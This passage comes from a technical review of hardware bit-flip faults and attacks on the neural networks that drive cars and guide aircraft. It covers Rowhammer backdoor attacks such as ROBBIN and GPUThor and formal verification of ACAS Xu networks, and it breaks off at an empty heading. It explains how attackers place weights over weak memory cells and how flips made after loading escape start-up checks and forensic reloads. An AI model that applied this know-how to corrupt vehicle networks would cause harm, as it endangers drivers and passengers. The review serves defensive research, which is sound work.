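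Zhao's group drew the random moments only from between 20 and 40 seconds into the run, when the car was moving fast and had already closed some of the gap. A flip at an arbitrary point in a long drive would be less likely to cause an immediate crash. But a weight flipped on an empty road could still cause a crash later, because it can stay in memory until the car meets traffic, unless a restart clears it or the driver notices something wrong first.

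The results varied widely with the type of fault. Acceleration alone caused forward collisions in 43.75% of runs and no side collisions. Steering right caused a lane departure in every run and a side collision in 87.5%. When the flips combined acceleration with steering right, every run ended in a collision. Four of the five fault types involved steering, which helps explain why side collisions were the most common kind of collision on average.

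### How strong the comparison is

Zhao's group report that STAFI found 29.56 times as many hazards as the best alternative. This figure matches the sum of STAFI's two hazard rates, 118.25%, divided by the 4% rate for random flips in the top 20 weights. The sum counts some runs twice, and the 4% includes a 1% rate at which the network leaves its lane even without bit flips. The comparison group also had so few hazards that a few more would change the ratio a lot, so the collision rates are easier to interpret.

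Schmedding's experiments suggest that the search outperformed the alternatives partly because only the search could flip exponent bits. When Schmedding's group flipped random bits in OpenPilot's top 50 weights, the car followed too closely in 7.9% of runs and left its lane in 16.3%. When Zhao's group flipped sign bits in the top 50, the rates were 0% and 1%. The studies used different scenarios, so the gap may have other causes, but comparing the search with random exponent flips in important weights would have been a fairer test.

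The 400 runs also contain far fewer than 400 different faults. The search works on recorded drives and has one goal for each fault type, so repeated runs of the same type probably used the same two bits. The results are strong evidence that this network has a few very dangerous pairs of bits. They don't show how common such pairs are, which we would need to know to estimate the risk from radiation.

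Simulating 60 seconds of driving for each of the 186 million bits in Supercombo's convolution weights would take about 354 years on one simulator running in real time. Researchers therefore have to use recorded drives to find candidate bits first, then use the simulator to find out which of them cause crashes. This search may miss bits that distort the path only slightly on recorded drives but cause a crash when the error builds up from frame to frame.

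### From the simulator to a real car

The main experiments used OpenPilot 0.8.9, which is several years old. Zhao and colleagues ran a smaller test on version 0.10.3, which has a redesigned network and stores its weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers. This format has five exponent bits, compared with eight in the 32-bit format, so the largest errors are much smaller. Flipping the top exponent bit of 0.5 gives $2^{15}$, or 32,768, in the 16-bit format and $2^{127}$ in the 32-bit format.

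That is still large enough to ruin a calculation. In 40 runs, flips chosen to target acceleration caused forward collisions in 27.5%, and the car left its lane in half. With so few runs, the true collision rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 43%. The intact network caused no hazards. There were no side collisions, but the researchers did not test the steering faults that had caused most of them in the older version. The newer version is therefore still vulnerable, though nobody has shown that it is as vulnerable as the older one.

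Zhao's group do not mention a simulated driver or automatic emergency braking in their runs, so the collision rates are best read as what happens when nothing outside OpenPilot intervenes. An alert driver would surely prevent some of the crashes. But when the flips steered the car right, the car took an average of 1.32 seconds to reach a hazard and 2.93 seconds to collide, so a driver who had looked away would have very little time to react. Emergency braking that doesn't depend on the corrupted network could prevent some of the forward collisions, but is less likely to help when the car swerves into the next lane.

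Error correction (ECC) could matter even more, since it fails to correct a double flip only if both bits are in the same memory word. A 64-bit word holds just two 32-bit weights, and the search can take its bits from any of the top 100. If the two bits are in different words, ECC corrects each flip separately and the car is unaffected.

If both bits are in the same word, the memory reports an error the next time the computer reads that word. A driving network that runs 20 times a second could trigger the report within a twentieth of a second, as long as it reads the weight from main memory on each run. Even the fastest faults in Zhao's tests typically became hazardous more than a second after that. A car might avoid most of the collisions if it used this time to reload its weights or switch to a backup, but if it only logged the error, it would be no safer than a car without ECC. Neither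 group simulated any response to the error report.

### Tests on drones and aircraft

Wan and colleagues tested random rather than adversarial bit errors in a closed-loop simulation of a drone that flies indoors using one forward-facing camera. They measured how far it flew before hitting something. Higher rates of bit flips in the weights shortened the flights. These flips did more harm than brief errors in the camera image or in the network's intermediate results, because a convolution layer applies the same weight across the whole image.

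Wan's group also compared three 16-bit storage formats that divide the bits differently between the whole and fractional parts of a number. The format with four bits for the whole part tolerated flips better than the one with ten. The highest of those bits is worth 8 in the first format and 512 in the second, so flipping it causes a smaller error in the first.

The drone's first two convolution layers were relatively robust, because the steps after them discard many faulty values. The layer that directly selects the drone's action was the most vulnerable. Schmedding's group, however, found that errors in early layers did the most damage in their driving networks. Engineers therefore can't assume that the same layers need protection in different vehicles.

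Other drone studies measure how bit errors affect the flight. *MAVFI* (2021) examines how silent errors change a drone's flight time and its chance of completing a mission. *BERRY* (2023) trains drone networks to tolerate the bit errors of low-voltage memory and tests them in 72 navigation scenarios. There seems to be no published drone study that searches for the most damaging bits and then tests a flight with those bits flipped, as STAFI does for cars.

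The gap is wider for aircraft, as nobody appears to have published a closed-loop test of bit flips in a collision-avoidance network such as ACAS Xu. Tests of intact networks show the need for one, because the danger in a network's advice may appear only when the simulation follows the encounter to its end. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) describes a simulated encounter in which an aircraft had already cleared the path of a much faster one when the network advised it to turn. The turn took it back into the other aircraft's path and caused a near mid-air collision.

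A bit-flip test of this kind should take much less computation than the OpenPilot experiments, because the ACAS Xu networks are small and the simulator would only have to calculate the positions and motion of two aircraft, without generating camera images.

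## Attacks that flip bits in real hardware

The searches for damaging bits assume that an attacker can flip any bit they choose. Rowhammer, which flips bits in DRAM by repeatedly accessing nearby rows, works only on unusually weak cells, whose positions differ from chip to chip. *ROBBIN* cites an earlier measurement in which 0.05% of cells were this weak.

Attackers get around this by controlling where the weights are stored. An operating system allocates DRAM in pages of 4 kilobytes, or 32,768 bits. Attackers first test the memory to map its weak cells. They then get the operating system to place a page of weights so that a weak cell holds the bit they want to flip, and hammer the rows around it.

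A rough calculation shows why this can work even though weak cells are rare. A gigabyte of memory contains 262,144 pages of 4 KB each. If one cell in 2,000 is weak and the weak cells are randomly placed, about 131 pages are expected to have a weak cell at any given position, but only 0.07 to have weak cells at two given positions. An attacker can therefore usually get one chosen flip in a page, but rarely two. Ordinary ECC would correct the single flip, and two chosen flips in the same 64-bit word are much harder to arrange.

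### Attacks through a processor's memory

In *DeepHammer* (2020), Fan Yao, Adnan Siraj Rakin and Deliang Fan used Rowhammer to lower the accuracy of neural networks on an ordinary processor, with the attacker's program running on the same machine. Rakin and Fan had helped devise the search in *Bit-Flip Attack* a year earlier.

Later attacks planted backdoors, which leave the network working normally until a trigger appears in the image. OneFlip (2025) does this by flipping a single bit in a network with 32-bit floating-point weights. *ROBBIN* (August 2026) points out that hammering a memory row to flip a chosen bit also flips every other weak cell that responds, including some in weights that the attacker wanted to leave unchanged.

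*ROBBIN* tested OneFlip on a desktop computer with three 8-gigabyte memory modules from different manufacturers. "Trigger success" in the table is the share of images with the trigger that the network assigned to the attacker's class. Without any flips, ResNet-20 classified 90.21% of ordinary images correctly and VGG-16 classified 93.34%.

| Memory module | Pages with weak cells | ResNet-20, trigger success | ResNet-20, ordinary accuracy | VGG-16, trigger success | VGG-16, ordinary accuracy |
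|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 7.1% | – | – | 77.3% | 75.2% |
| Micron | 36.7% | 83.2% | 77.7% | 85.6% | 52.5% |
| Samsung | 60.9% | 66.7% | 64.2% | 70.1% | 66.7% |

(For ResNet-20 on the SK Hynix module, *ROBBIN* reports only that OneFlip performed well.)

With the Micron module, the backdoored VGG-16 misclassified almost half of ordinary images, so its owner would probably notice. In a car, that many errors would be dangerous even without the trigger.

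*ROBBIN* uses the extra flips. For each page of weights, it tries several physical pages, applies every flip the hardware would cause there, and keeps the placement that most improves the backdoor without reducing ordinary accuracy too much. For the same floating-point networks, trigger success was about 90% or higher and ordinary accuracy was about 85% or higher on all three modules. On an 8-bit ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, trigger success was 97.7%, and ordinary accuracy fell from 88.8% to 84.9%.

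The comparison may be somewhat unfair to OneFlip. *ROBBIN* hammers each page long enough for the pattern of flips to become stable, which also produces more unwanted flips. An attacker who needed only one flip could try hammering less, although the result would be less predictable.

The trigger, a patch that covers about a tenth of the image, also causes many errors without any bit flips. In an undamaged ResNet-20, it produced the wrong answer for 49% of images in the floating-point version and 62% in the 8-bit version. With the flips, these figures rose to 90% and 95% on the Micron module. A sticker could cover a tenth of a cropped picture of a road sign, but against a network that processes the whole camera image, an attacker would need a far larger object or one very close to the lens.

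*BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026) extended the method to a network that runs on a graphics processor but keeps its weights in memory shared with the main processor. This arrangement is common in compact computers, including many in cars. The test machine was a desktop with an Intel Core i7-8700 and 8 gigabytes of DDR4 memory. Across three image networks, each in an 8-bit and a 32-bit version, trigger success averaged 88.9% and ordinary accuracy averaged 86.3%. Every targeted page of weights went to the intended place in memory, and every planned flip occurred.

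The attacker in this test had many advantages. The attacking program was written with knowledge of the network and the software that ran it. It could read the file of weights and pause the victim's program at two chosen moments, and it had mapped the weak cells in advance.

### Attacks through graphics memory

Larger graphics cards have their own memory, usually of a type called GDDR. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer bit flips in GDDR memory. The researchers used an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6, and switched ECC off. Their attacker runs a program with ordinary user rights on a card shared with the victim, as can happen in a cloud data centre.

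They found only eight flips in the four memory banks they hammered (a bank is a block of a memory chip that operates independently), but these were enough to damage five image networks with 16-bit floating-point weights. One flip in the top exponent bit of a weight lowered accuracy by 56% to 80%. A flip at a random position in a 16-bit weight has a one-in-16 chance of hitting that bit, so eight flips have about a 40% chance of hitting it at least once. The attack works on almost any weight. The newer OpenPilot version that Zhao's group tested stores its weights in the same format.

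The attacks GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach followed in spring 2026. They corrupted page tables, the records that determine which parts of memory a program may use. By changing an entry, the attacker's program could reach other programs' memory and eventually take over the whole computer. An attacker with that control can write any value into any of a neural network's weights and no longer depends on which memory cells are weak.

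ECC stopped all of these attacks because they caused too few flips for two to fall close together. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, August 2026) described a way of hammering harder that produced thousands of times as many flips. The table gives the paper's comparison for the A6000 with ECC off. The IOMMU is a hardware barrier that limits which parts of main memory a device such as a graphics card can reach.

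| Attack | Flips per gigabyte | What the attackers achieved |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Lowered the accuracy of image networks |
| GeForge | 18 | Took over the computer with the IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Took over the computer with the IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Took over the computer with the IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Took over the computer with ECC on |

More flips also make an attack faster. With ECC off, finding a usable flip on the A6000 took more than 20 hours with the 2025 method and about 20 seconds with GPUThor.

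Lin and colleagues flipped bits on four workstation cards, the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, but could switch ECC on only for the A6000. The other three were in a cloud service that didn't allow it, so the researchers inferred the danger for those cards from the double and triple flips they saw with ECC off. Their paper therefore supports a takeover of a computer with ECC on only for the A6000, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported that the attack can do this using any of the four.

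With ECC on, the A6000 detected but could not correct 94 errors in four memory banks, about one per hour of hammering. It also had one triple flip that ECC treated as a single flip, so ECC changed a fourth bit without reporting a problem.

The two kinds of error would affect a driving network very differently. After a detected error, the card keeps running for about 10 milliseconds before it stops every program and needs a reset. OpenPilot runs its network every 50 milliseconds, so on such a card the corrupted data could affect one output at most. The attack would then amount to repeated shutdowns, which are hazardous at speed, but a car's designers can plan for them.

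The undetected triple flip is more worrying because the network would keep using the wrong values. ECC on this card works on 16-byte blocks, which can each hold eight 16-bit weights. If the four changed bits were at random positions in a block of weights, there would be a 23% chance that at least one was a top exponent bit. But one such error in four banks is too little data to estimate how often this would happen.

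Ten milliseconds is long enough to take over a computer. Lin's group judged that 26 of the 94 detected errors, along with the triple flip, could have been used to corrupt page tables. The attack took four days to prepare and less than two minutes to carry out.

NVIDIA has changed its advice in response. After GPUHammer, it told owners to switch on ECC. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* lists NVIDIA's Jetson range of small computers for robots and other machines among the products concerned. NVIDIA issued a new notice in August 2026, and OSG (2026), a body that supports research computing, summarised it. NVIDIA now advises owners to combine ECC with the IOMMU, watch for memory errors and review who shares each card. A driver update alone does not solve the problem.

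According to the same summary, NVIDIA believes a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover. That is true for the errors that ECC detected, which Lin's group could exploit only with the IOMMU off. But with the triple flip, the group took over the computer with the IOMMU on.

Lin's group found no flips when they tried GPUThor on several other cards, including the A10, the L4 and the RTX 4090. They can't tell whether those cards resist Rowhammer or whether a different access pattern would flip their bits.

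### Voltage glitches

An attacker who can reach the hardware can also briefly lower a chip's supply voltage, which can make it skip an instruction or read the wrong value from memory. Hsiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Glitch in the Sky*, studied this attack on the fail-safe logic of PX4, an open-source autopilot for drones. The fail-safe monitors the radio link, satellite positioning and battery, and can make the drone hover, return or land when something goes wrong. They report that a well-timed voltage drop can suppress or change this response.

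Their imagined attacker intercepts the flight controller on its way to the customer and hides a small circuit board inside the housing. The experiment instead used a development board with the same family of processor as many PX4 controllers, and ran the fail-safe logic without some of the surrounding software. The program under test also signalled when to cause the glitch, whereas an implant in a working drone would have to detect the right moment without that signal.

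The board did not run a neural network. Hsiao's group only had to disrupt a simple decision at a known point in a short program, but an attacker would need very precise timing to corrupt a chosen bit of a network's parameters as they load.

In 2023, researchers in Berlin with physical access to the circuit board of Tesla's Autopilot computer used voltage glitching to gain full control of its operating system. They then extracted software and data, which was their aim. An attacker with the same control could also change the driving network's parameters in memory, without having to flip bits one at a time.

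### How close the experiments come to a vehicle

None of these attacks changed the parameters of a driving or flight network on a vehicle's own computer. The Rowhammer attacks on networks targeted image classifiers running on desktop machines and workstation graphics cards. Zhao's group showed how chosen bit flips affect OpenPilot's driving, but made the flips in software. To show that Rowhammer can cause such flips in a car, researchers would have to hammer the memory of a real car computer while it runs its driving software.

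There is no obvious reason why memory in vehicles should be immune. Embedded computers often use LPDDR, a low-power form of DRAM. In *GPUHammer*, Lin and colleagues cite earlier tests in which bits in LPDDR4 could flip after as few as 4,800 activations of a nearby row, compared with 10,000 in DDR4 and 139,000 in the older DDR3. However, the testers used special equipment, and an attacker's program would also have to evade the chip's built-in Rowhammer protection.

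ECC is a more definite obstacle. On NVIDIA's DRIVE computers for cars, ECC is on by default in the safety version of the software for production hardware and off by default in the development version, according to NVIDIA's *DRAM Error-Correcting Code*. *GPUHammer* assumes that ECC is off, and a flip like the one it used would have no effect on a car with the safety version. Tests on the development version could therefore easily overstate the danger to cars on the road.

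### Whether vehicles run an attacker's code

Every Rowhammer attack described here needs the attacker's program to run on the same computer as the network. Cloud companies sell this kind of access, and *ROBBIN* assumes a long-running service on a shared machine. These attacks are less plausible on a car's driving computer, which normally runs only software that the manufacturer has chosen. They are even less plausible on a flight computer that accepts no outside programs.

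The attack would also be slow, because the attacker has to map the weak cells in each car separately. If the mapping took four days, as the preparation did on the A6000 with ECC on, a program in a car that drives for an hour a day would need more than three months. Since a restart clears the flips, the program would also have to place the weights and hammer again on every drive.

However, a manufacturer's software includes parts from many suppliers. If an attacker corrupts one of them, the manufacturer would sign it along with everything else, and the next update could carry it into every car. Rowhammer needs no special rights, so even a minor component could attempt it. A car also keeps the same memory chips for years, so a map of their weak cells stays useful after each restart. Hsiao's hidden circuit board also relies on suppliers and deliveries.

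This reply is plausible, but no experiment here has tested the attack route it describes. How strong the reply is also depends on how the vehicle's computers are arranged. A malicious entertainment program can't hammer the driving computer's memory from a separate computer, but it may be able to if the manufacturer runs both functions on one chip with shared DRAM. An engineer can check which programs share memory with the driving network in a particular car.

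### Whether an attacker would bother

The other common objection is that anyone with this much access could do simpler harm. This applies to *BridgeHammer* because its attacker can pause the victim's program. On an ordinary Linux system, that usually takes the same user rights as the victim or higher, and a program with those rights could stop the network. The objection also applies to the takeovers through graphics memory, since an attacker who controls the whole computer might send false steering commands directly. Someone who can open a drone to fit a circuit board could also damage its motors.

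An attacker who corrupts the parameters can get past checks that would catch a cruder attack. A car that verifies its software and weights file at start-up would reject an altered file, but Wang and colleagues flip bits after the weights have loaded, when this check has already passed. Later checks that cover only the program code would also miss the flips. To catch them, the car would have to keep comparing the weights in memory with a clean copy, as the model of air data unit on Qantas flight 72 did with its program. *ROBBIN* points out that investigators who reload the network from storage before examining it will find nothing wrong.

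Flipping bits also lets an attacker choose which inputs make the network fail. Stopping the network would probably cause an alert and a handover to the driver, but a backdoor could leave the car driving normally for months until its trigger appeared.

These are good reasons for an attacker to corrupt parameters, but not necessarily to use Rowhammer. Someone who already controls the computer can write new weights straight into memory after the start-up check, and a restart will erase that evidence too. Because that attacker could replace the entire network, the car would have to detect the change, and the original network's tolerance of a few flips would not help.

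Tolerance to bit flips helps against an attacker who can disturb the memory but can't write to it, such as a malicious component with few privileges. The analysis must then allow for a realistic number of flips for such an attack. Zhang's group allows one altered parameter by default, which is far too few for *ROBBIN*. That attack caused 70 to 86 flips in an 8-bit ResNet-20 and 201 to 434 in an 8-bit VGG-16. It needs so many because it has to use whatever flips occur in the chip, while a search can pick the most harmful ones. A limit of two or three flips may be enough for cosmic rays, but it would not cover this attack.

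## Mathematical proof that a network tolerates bit flips

A search can find a dangerous bit flip, but if it finds nothing, one may still exist. Formal verification aims either to prove that a network keeps a stated property under every bit flip within a set limit, or to find a counterexample, which is a specific flip and input that together break the property. Zhang and colleagues describe their tool, BFAVerifier, as the first to do this for quantized networks. They applied it to small networks that recognize handwritten digits and to networks for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

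### Why testing cannot cover every case

An ACAS Xu network is tiny, with 13,305 weights and biases, or 106,440 bits at 8 bits each. It takes in five numbers that describe the positions and motion of two aircraft and passes them through six middle layers of 50 neurons each. It outputs a score for each of five pieces of advice: turn weakly or strongly to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed.

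Suppose an attacker can alter $m$ parameters and flip up to $n$ bits in each. If the network has $K$ parameters of $Q$ bits, the number of possible attacks is

$$\binom{K}{m}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\binom{Q}{i}\right)^{m}$$

The factor $\binom{K}{m}$ counts the ways to choose the parameters, and the sum counts the ways to flip bits within one of them. For an ACAS Xu network, this gives:

| What the attacker can flip | Possible attacks |
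|---|---|
| One bit | 106,440 |
| Up to two bits in one parameter | 478,980 |
| Up to four bits in one parameter | 2,155,410 |
| One bit in each of two parameters | 5,664,311,040 |

A computer could easily build all 106,440 networks with one flipped bit and run each on one input. But another aircraft can appear at any distance, angle and speed. Testing 100 values for each of the five inputs would produce 10 billion combinations and require about $10^{15}$ runs to cover single flips alone. A dangerous combination could still lie between two that testers had tried. Supercombo, the OpenPilot driving network, has far more bits, and its inputs include whole camera images.

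### The property to be proved

A property has two parts. The condition $\varphi$ describes the inputs it covers, such as "the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left", expressed as a range for each of the five numbers. The condition $\psi$ describes an acceptable output, such as "strong right has the highest score". If $N^{\rho}$ is the network after an attack $\rho$, the network tolerates bit flips when

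$$\varphi(x)\Rightarrow\psi\big(N^{\rho}(x)\big)$$

for every input $x$ and every attack $\rho$ within the limits $m$ and $n$. With $m=0$, this is the ordinary kind of robustness proof, in which the parameters stay intact.

Zhang and colleagues show that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially longer as the network grows. BFAVerifier therefore works in two stages. A fast method examines one parameter at a time and proves most of them safe, then a slow, exact solver checks the rest.

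### How a corrupted parameter becomes a range

The fast method replaces a parameter with a range that contains every value an attack could give it. Flipping one bit of the 8-bit integer 85 can produce 21, 69, 81, 84, 87, 93, 117 or −43. BFAVerifier analyses positive and negative values separately, first the range from 21 to 117 and then −43. At a step size of 0.01, these integers represent weights from 0.21 to 1.17 and a weight of −0.43.

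The tool then calculates how far the range can move the network's outputs. Suppose the weight lies between $w_l$ and $w_u$, and multiplies a signal $s$ that lies between $l$ and $u$. The signal can't be negative, because it comes from a ReLU. The product is then within these limits:

$$ws\in\begin{cases}[\,w_l\,l,\;w_u\,u\,] & \text{if } w_l\ge 0\\[2pt] [\,w_l\,u,\;w_u\,l\,] & \text{if } w_u\le 0\end{cases}$$

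Multiplying a signal between 0.9 and 1.1 by the positive range gives a product between 0.19 and 1.29, and multiplying it by the weight of −0.43 gives a product between −0.47 and −0.39. A single range from −0.43 to 1.17 would also include products around zero, which no single flip can cause.

BFAVerifier extends a method called DeepPoly to carry such limits through the later layers. DeepPoly gives each neuron a lower and an upper limit, both straight-line functions of the neurons before it, and traces them back to the network's inputs. The limits are exact for multiplication by fixed weights and for addition, but not for a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative. If the ReLU's input lies between −1 and 1, DeepPoly encloses the bend in the ReLU between two straight lines. When the input is 0, the ReLU outputs 0, but the upper line allows 0.5.

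This excess can build up from layer to layer, so the final limits contain every output the corrupted network can produce and some that it can't. If the correct answer scores highest everywhere within those limits, the parameter is safe. Otherwise the tool splits the range in half, trims each half to the values that flips can produce, and tries again. It stops when it has proved every piece safe, or when it fails on a piece that contains only one value, in which case the parameter is left undecided.

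Zhang and colleagues compared their method with building a separate network for every attack and running DeepPoly on each. They tested both methods on 28 digit-reading networks, using a sample of the parameters in each layer. For the 8-bit networks, their method took about 15 hours of graphics-processor time, while the simple one took 488. Their method also proved at least as many parameters safe.

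### A four-bit network, flip by flip

The toy network from earlier sections is small enough to check completely. It has eight 4-bit weights, so there are 32 possible single-bit flips. If both inputs vary between 0.9 and 1.1, the second middle neuron also stays in that range, and the intact network always chooses the first class.

The weight between the second middle neuron and the second output is −0.143, stored as the integer −1, or 1111 in binary. Flipping one of the three lower bits gives −2, −3 or −5, which are weights from −0.714 to −0.286. The second output then lies between −0.79 and −0.26, below the first output of 0, so one calculation proves that none of the three flips changes the network's choice. Flipping the sign bit, as shown earlier, makes the network choose the wrong class for every input in the range.

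One bit in the other weights is also dangerous. The weight between the second middle neuron and the first output is 0, stored as 0000, and flipping its sign bit gives −8, a weight of −1.143. This pulls the first output below −1 while the second stays near −0.14, so the network again picks the second class. The remaining 30 flips never change the answer. Six of the eight weights are therefore entirely safe, but the network is not robust to single bit flips, because two of the 32 possible flips change its answer.

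### What the exact solver does

BFAVerifier passes the undecided parameters to Gurobi, a commercial solver, as a mixed-integer linear program. This is a list of linear equations and inequalities in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers, here 0 or 1. Let $w_i$ be the original value of an undecided parameter and $w_i^1,\dots,w_i^R$ the values that flips could give it. The program describes the corruption as

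$$\tilde w_i=w_i+\sum_{j=1}^{R}(w_i^j-w_i)\,\delta_i^j,\qquad \sum_i\sum_{j=1}^{R}\delta_i^j=1$$

Each $\delta$ is either 0 or 1. Exactly one is 1, so exactly one parameter takes one of its corrupted values. For an 8-bit parameter, $R$ is 8 with one flip, 36 with up to two and 162 with up to four. Other binary variables record whether each ReLU passes its signal or outputs zero, which removes the excess that the straight lines introduced. The last inequalities require the network's answer to be wrong.

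If the solver finds numbers that satisfy all the constraints, they give a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the corrupted network on that input. If the solver shows that no such numbers exist, the network tolerates the attack. That conclusion is harder to check because solvers like Gurobi calculate with rounded numbers and accept very small violations of the constraints. A regulator might therefore reasonably want independent confirmation.

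### The ACAS Xu results

Zhang and colleagues used 45 retrained networks with the same structure as the original ACAS Xu networks and comparable accuracy, because DeepPoly could prove few of the standard safety properties for the originals even without bit flips. They converted the retrained networks to 8 bits, checked ten properties on each, and kept the 55 combinations of network and property for which the proof succeeded with intact parameters. Every counterexample therefore results from bit flips rather than from a fault the network already had.

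For each combination, they allowed up to one, two or four flips in any one parameter, which made 165 tasks. The exact solver had one hour per task. Zhang and colleagues published the work in the *Proceedings of the ACM on Programming Languages* in April 2025. The totals in this table are sums of the rows in their February preprint:

| Situation and correct advice | Tasks | Proved | Counterexample | Timed out | Parameters proved safe |
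|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft ahead and approaching: weak left | 24 | 0 | 24 | 0 | 99.8% |
| Aircraft ahead and approaching: weak right | 27 | 1 | 26 | 0 | 99.9% |
| Aircraft ahead and approaching: strong left | 24 | 0 | 23 | 1 | 99.9% |
| Aircraft ahead and approaching: strong right | 27 | 0 | 27 | 0 | 99.7% |
| Aircraft near, approaching from the left: strong right | 21 | 0 | 20 | 1 | 98.0% |
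| Aircraft far away: clear of conflict | 42 | 13 | 13 | 16 | 99.5% |
| Total | 165 | 14 | 133 | 18 | – |

The last column gives the average share of parameters that the fast method proved safe. A network passes only if all of its 13,305 parameters are safe, so it can fail even when this share is close to 100%. At 99.9%, about 13 parameters are undecided, and at 98%, about 266. One bad parameter among them is enough for a counterexample, just as two bad bits out of 32 were enough in the toy network.

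A single flipped bit was usually enough to break the property. Limits of two or four flips also allow a single flip, so a network that fails with one flip fails at every limit. All 24 weak-left tasks and all 27 strong-right tasks had counterexamples, including those that allowed only one flip, so each of those networks has at least one bit that breaks the property by itself. Excluding the property about distant aircraft, at least 38 of the 41 combinations have such a bit.

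The weak-right row has only one proof, which must be for a single flip, because a proof for two flips would also cover one. That network tolerates any single flip but not every double flip within one parameter, so the proof covers only the case that ordinary ECC already corrects.

A counterexample shows that for at least one position and speed in the stated range, some other advice scores at least as high as the correct advice. That doesn't mean the aircraft would crash. "Weak right" in place of "strong right" might make little difference, but "clear of conflict" could be fatal when another aircraft is straight ahead. The wrong advice might also last only a moment, until the aircraft move to positions where the corrupted network is right again. The table doesn't separate these cases, but a closed-loop simulation started from the counterexamples could.

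If engineers protected those 13 or 266 undecided parameters from any change, the proofs for all the others would together show that the network keeps the property when any one parameter is corrupted. Zhang and colleagues suggest using the results this way, and acknowledge that an attacker could also use the tool to find the bits worth flipping. In the ACAS Xu networks, the early layers had a higher proportion of undecided parameters than the later ones. In the small digit networks, the middle layers had the most.

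### Bounds on small changes and on probabilities

In an earlier paper, *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations* (2020), Weng and co-authors look for a limit $\varepsilon$ such that a network's answer stays the same even if every weight in a layer changes by up to $\varepsilon$. Zhang and colleagues note that this guarantee applies to individual inputs, while theirs covers a whole region of them.

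Like the bound from Tsai's group, such a limit is poorly suited to bit flips. In the toy network with both inputs at 1, the first output exceeds the second by 0.143. If every weight in the last layer can change by $\varepsilon$, that lead can shrink by $2\varepsilon$, so the guarantee holds only for $\varepsilon$ below 0.071. The smallest bit flip changes a weight by 0.143, so the guarantee covers no flips, even though 14 of the 16 single flips in that layer are harmless, including some that change a weight by more than 0.5.

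The approach does have an advantage for low-order bits, because it allows all the weights in a layer to change together. In an 8-bit network, a guarantee for changes of up to seven steps would cover any number of flips in the lowest three bits of every weight in the layer. BFAVerifier, as tested, covers only one parameter at a time. Engineers might therefore use such a guarantee for the low bits and protect the high bits in hardware. However, the guarantee would have to cover seven steps, and the one for the toy network covers less than one.

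*Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker et al., 2020) studies networks whose weights have probability distributions instead of fixed values. According to Zhang and colleagues, Wicker and co-authors find separate regions of weight values in which the network is safe. The probability that the network is safe is then at least the combined probability of those regions.

BFAVerifier's results support a similar calculation for random bit errors. Every parameter has eight bits, so a random flip is equally likely to hit any parameter. On average, at least 98% of flips would hit a parameter proved safe for the worst property in the table, and 99.9% for the best. At the upset rates estimated earlier for 40,000 feet without ECC, a network of 106,440 bits would suffer between 2.4 and 240 flips in a million hours. Even at the high rate and for the worst property, at most about five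 of those would hit an undecided parameter, compared with the Qantas unit's limit of 30 undetected failures.

This result is encouraging for random errors, but it covers only one property of one network. A parameter that is safe when the other aircraft is ahead may be dangerous when it is behind, so a full analysis would have to combine the undecided parameters from every situation in which the network gives advice. The proofs also don't protect against an attacker, who would target the bit in the counterexample.

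### Larger networks and wider input ranges

The results for the digit networks show that tolerance can be proved for some networks with over 100,000 parameters. The table combines results for two 8-bit networks, one with three middle layers of 100 neurons and the other with five, using 20 pictures for each network. The input range is how far each pixel may vary from the original picture, apparently in steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

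| Input range | Flips allowed in one parameter | Proved | Counterexample | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 4 | 39 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 39 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 38 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 37 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 25 | 1 | 14 |
| 4 | 2 | 21 | 2 | 17 |
| 4 | 4 | 19 | 3 | 18 |

Widening the input range from 2 to 4 steps made far more tasks time out than allowing extra flips did. A wider range leaves more neurons whose signal could be either positive or negative. Each one loosens the limits in the fast method and adds another on/off choice to the solver's problem.

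Zhang and colleagues infer that larger networks appear to tolerate bit flips better, but their smaller 8-bit networks don't follow this pattern neatly. With single flips and unaltered pictures, a network with five middle layers of 30 neurons and one with three layers of 50 both passed on all 20 pictures. A network with five layers of 50, larger than both, failed on every picture. Differences in training may matter as much as size.

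The method soon becomes impractical beyond 100 neurons per layer. Zhang and colleagues could not verify any of their larger networks within an hour. One task on a network with three middle layers of 512 neurons, or about 1.2 million parameters, took about 14 hours. Supercombo's convolution layers alone have nearly five times as many weights as that network and 45 times as many as the largest network in the table.

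Supercombo is also hard to verify because a corrupted convolution weight loosens the limits at every position in the image where the layer uses it. In addition, its weights are 32-bit floating-point numbers, and flipping one exponent bit can make a weight enormous. Zhang and colleagues consider proof a poor use of effort for such networks, since an attacker can almost always break them. They recommend demonstrating the weakness by attack or testing instead.

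It is also much harder to state a property for a network that processes camera images. Engineers can describe "an aircraft ahead and approaching" with five numerical ranges, but nobody can write down the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. A proof can cover small variations on particular recorded images, but that leaves out nearly everything a car will see.

Even for a small network, the proof depends on how the vehicle's computer stores the weights and biases and calculates with them. BFAVerifier's tests assume that biases are stored in 8 bits, like weights, and that the computer converts both to floating point before calculating. A proof for 8-bit biases wouldn't cover the 32-bit biases that Abumandour's group attacked. Zhang and colleagues say the tool can handle mixed formats by adjusting the ranges, but their tests don't cover this.

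### More than one corrupted parameter

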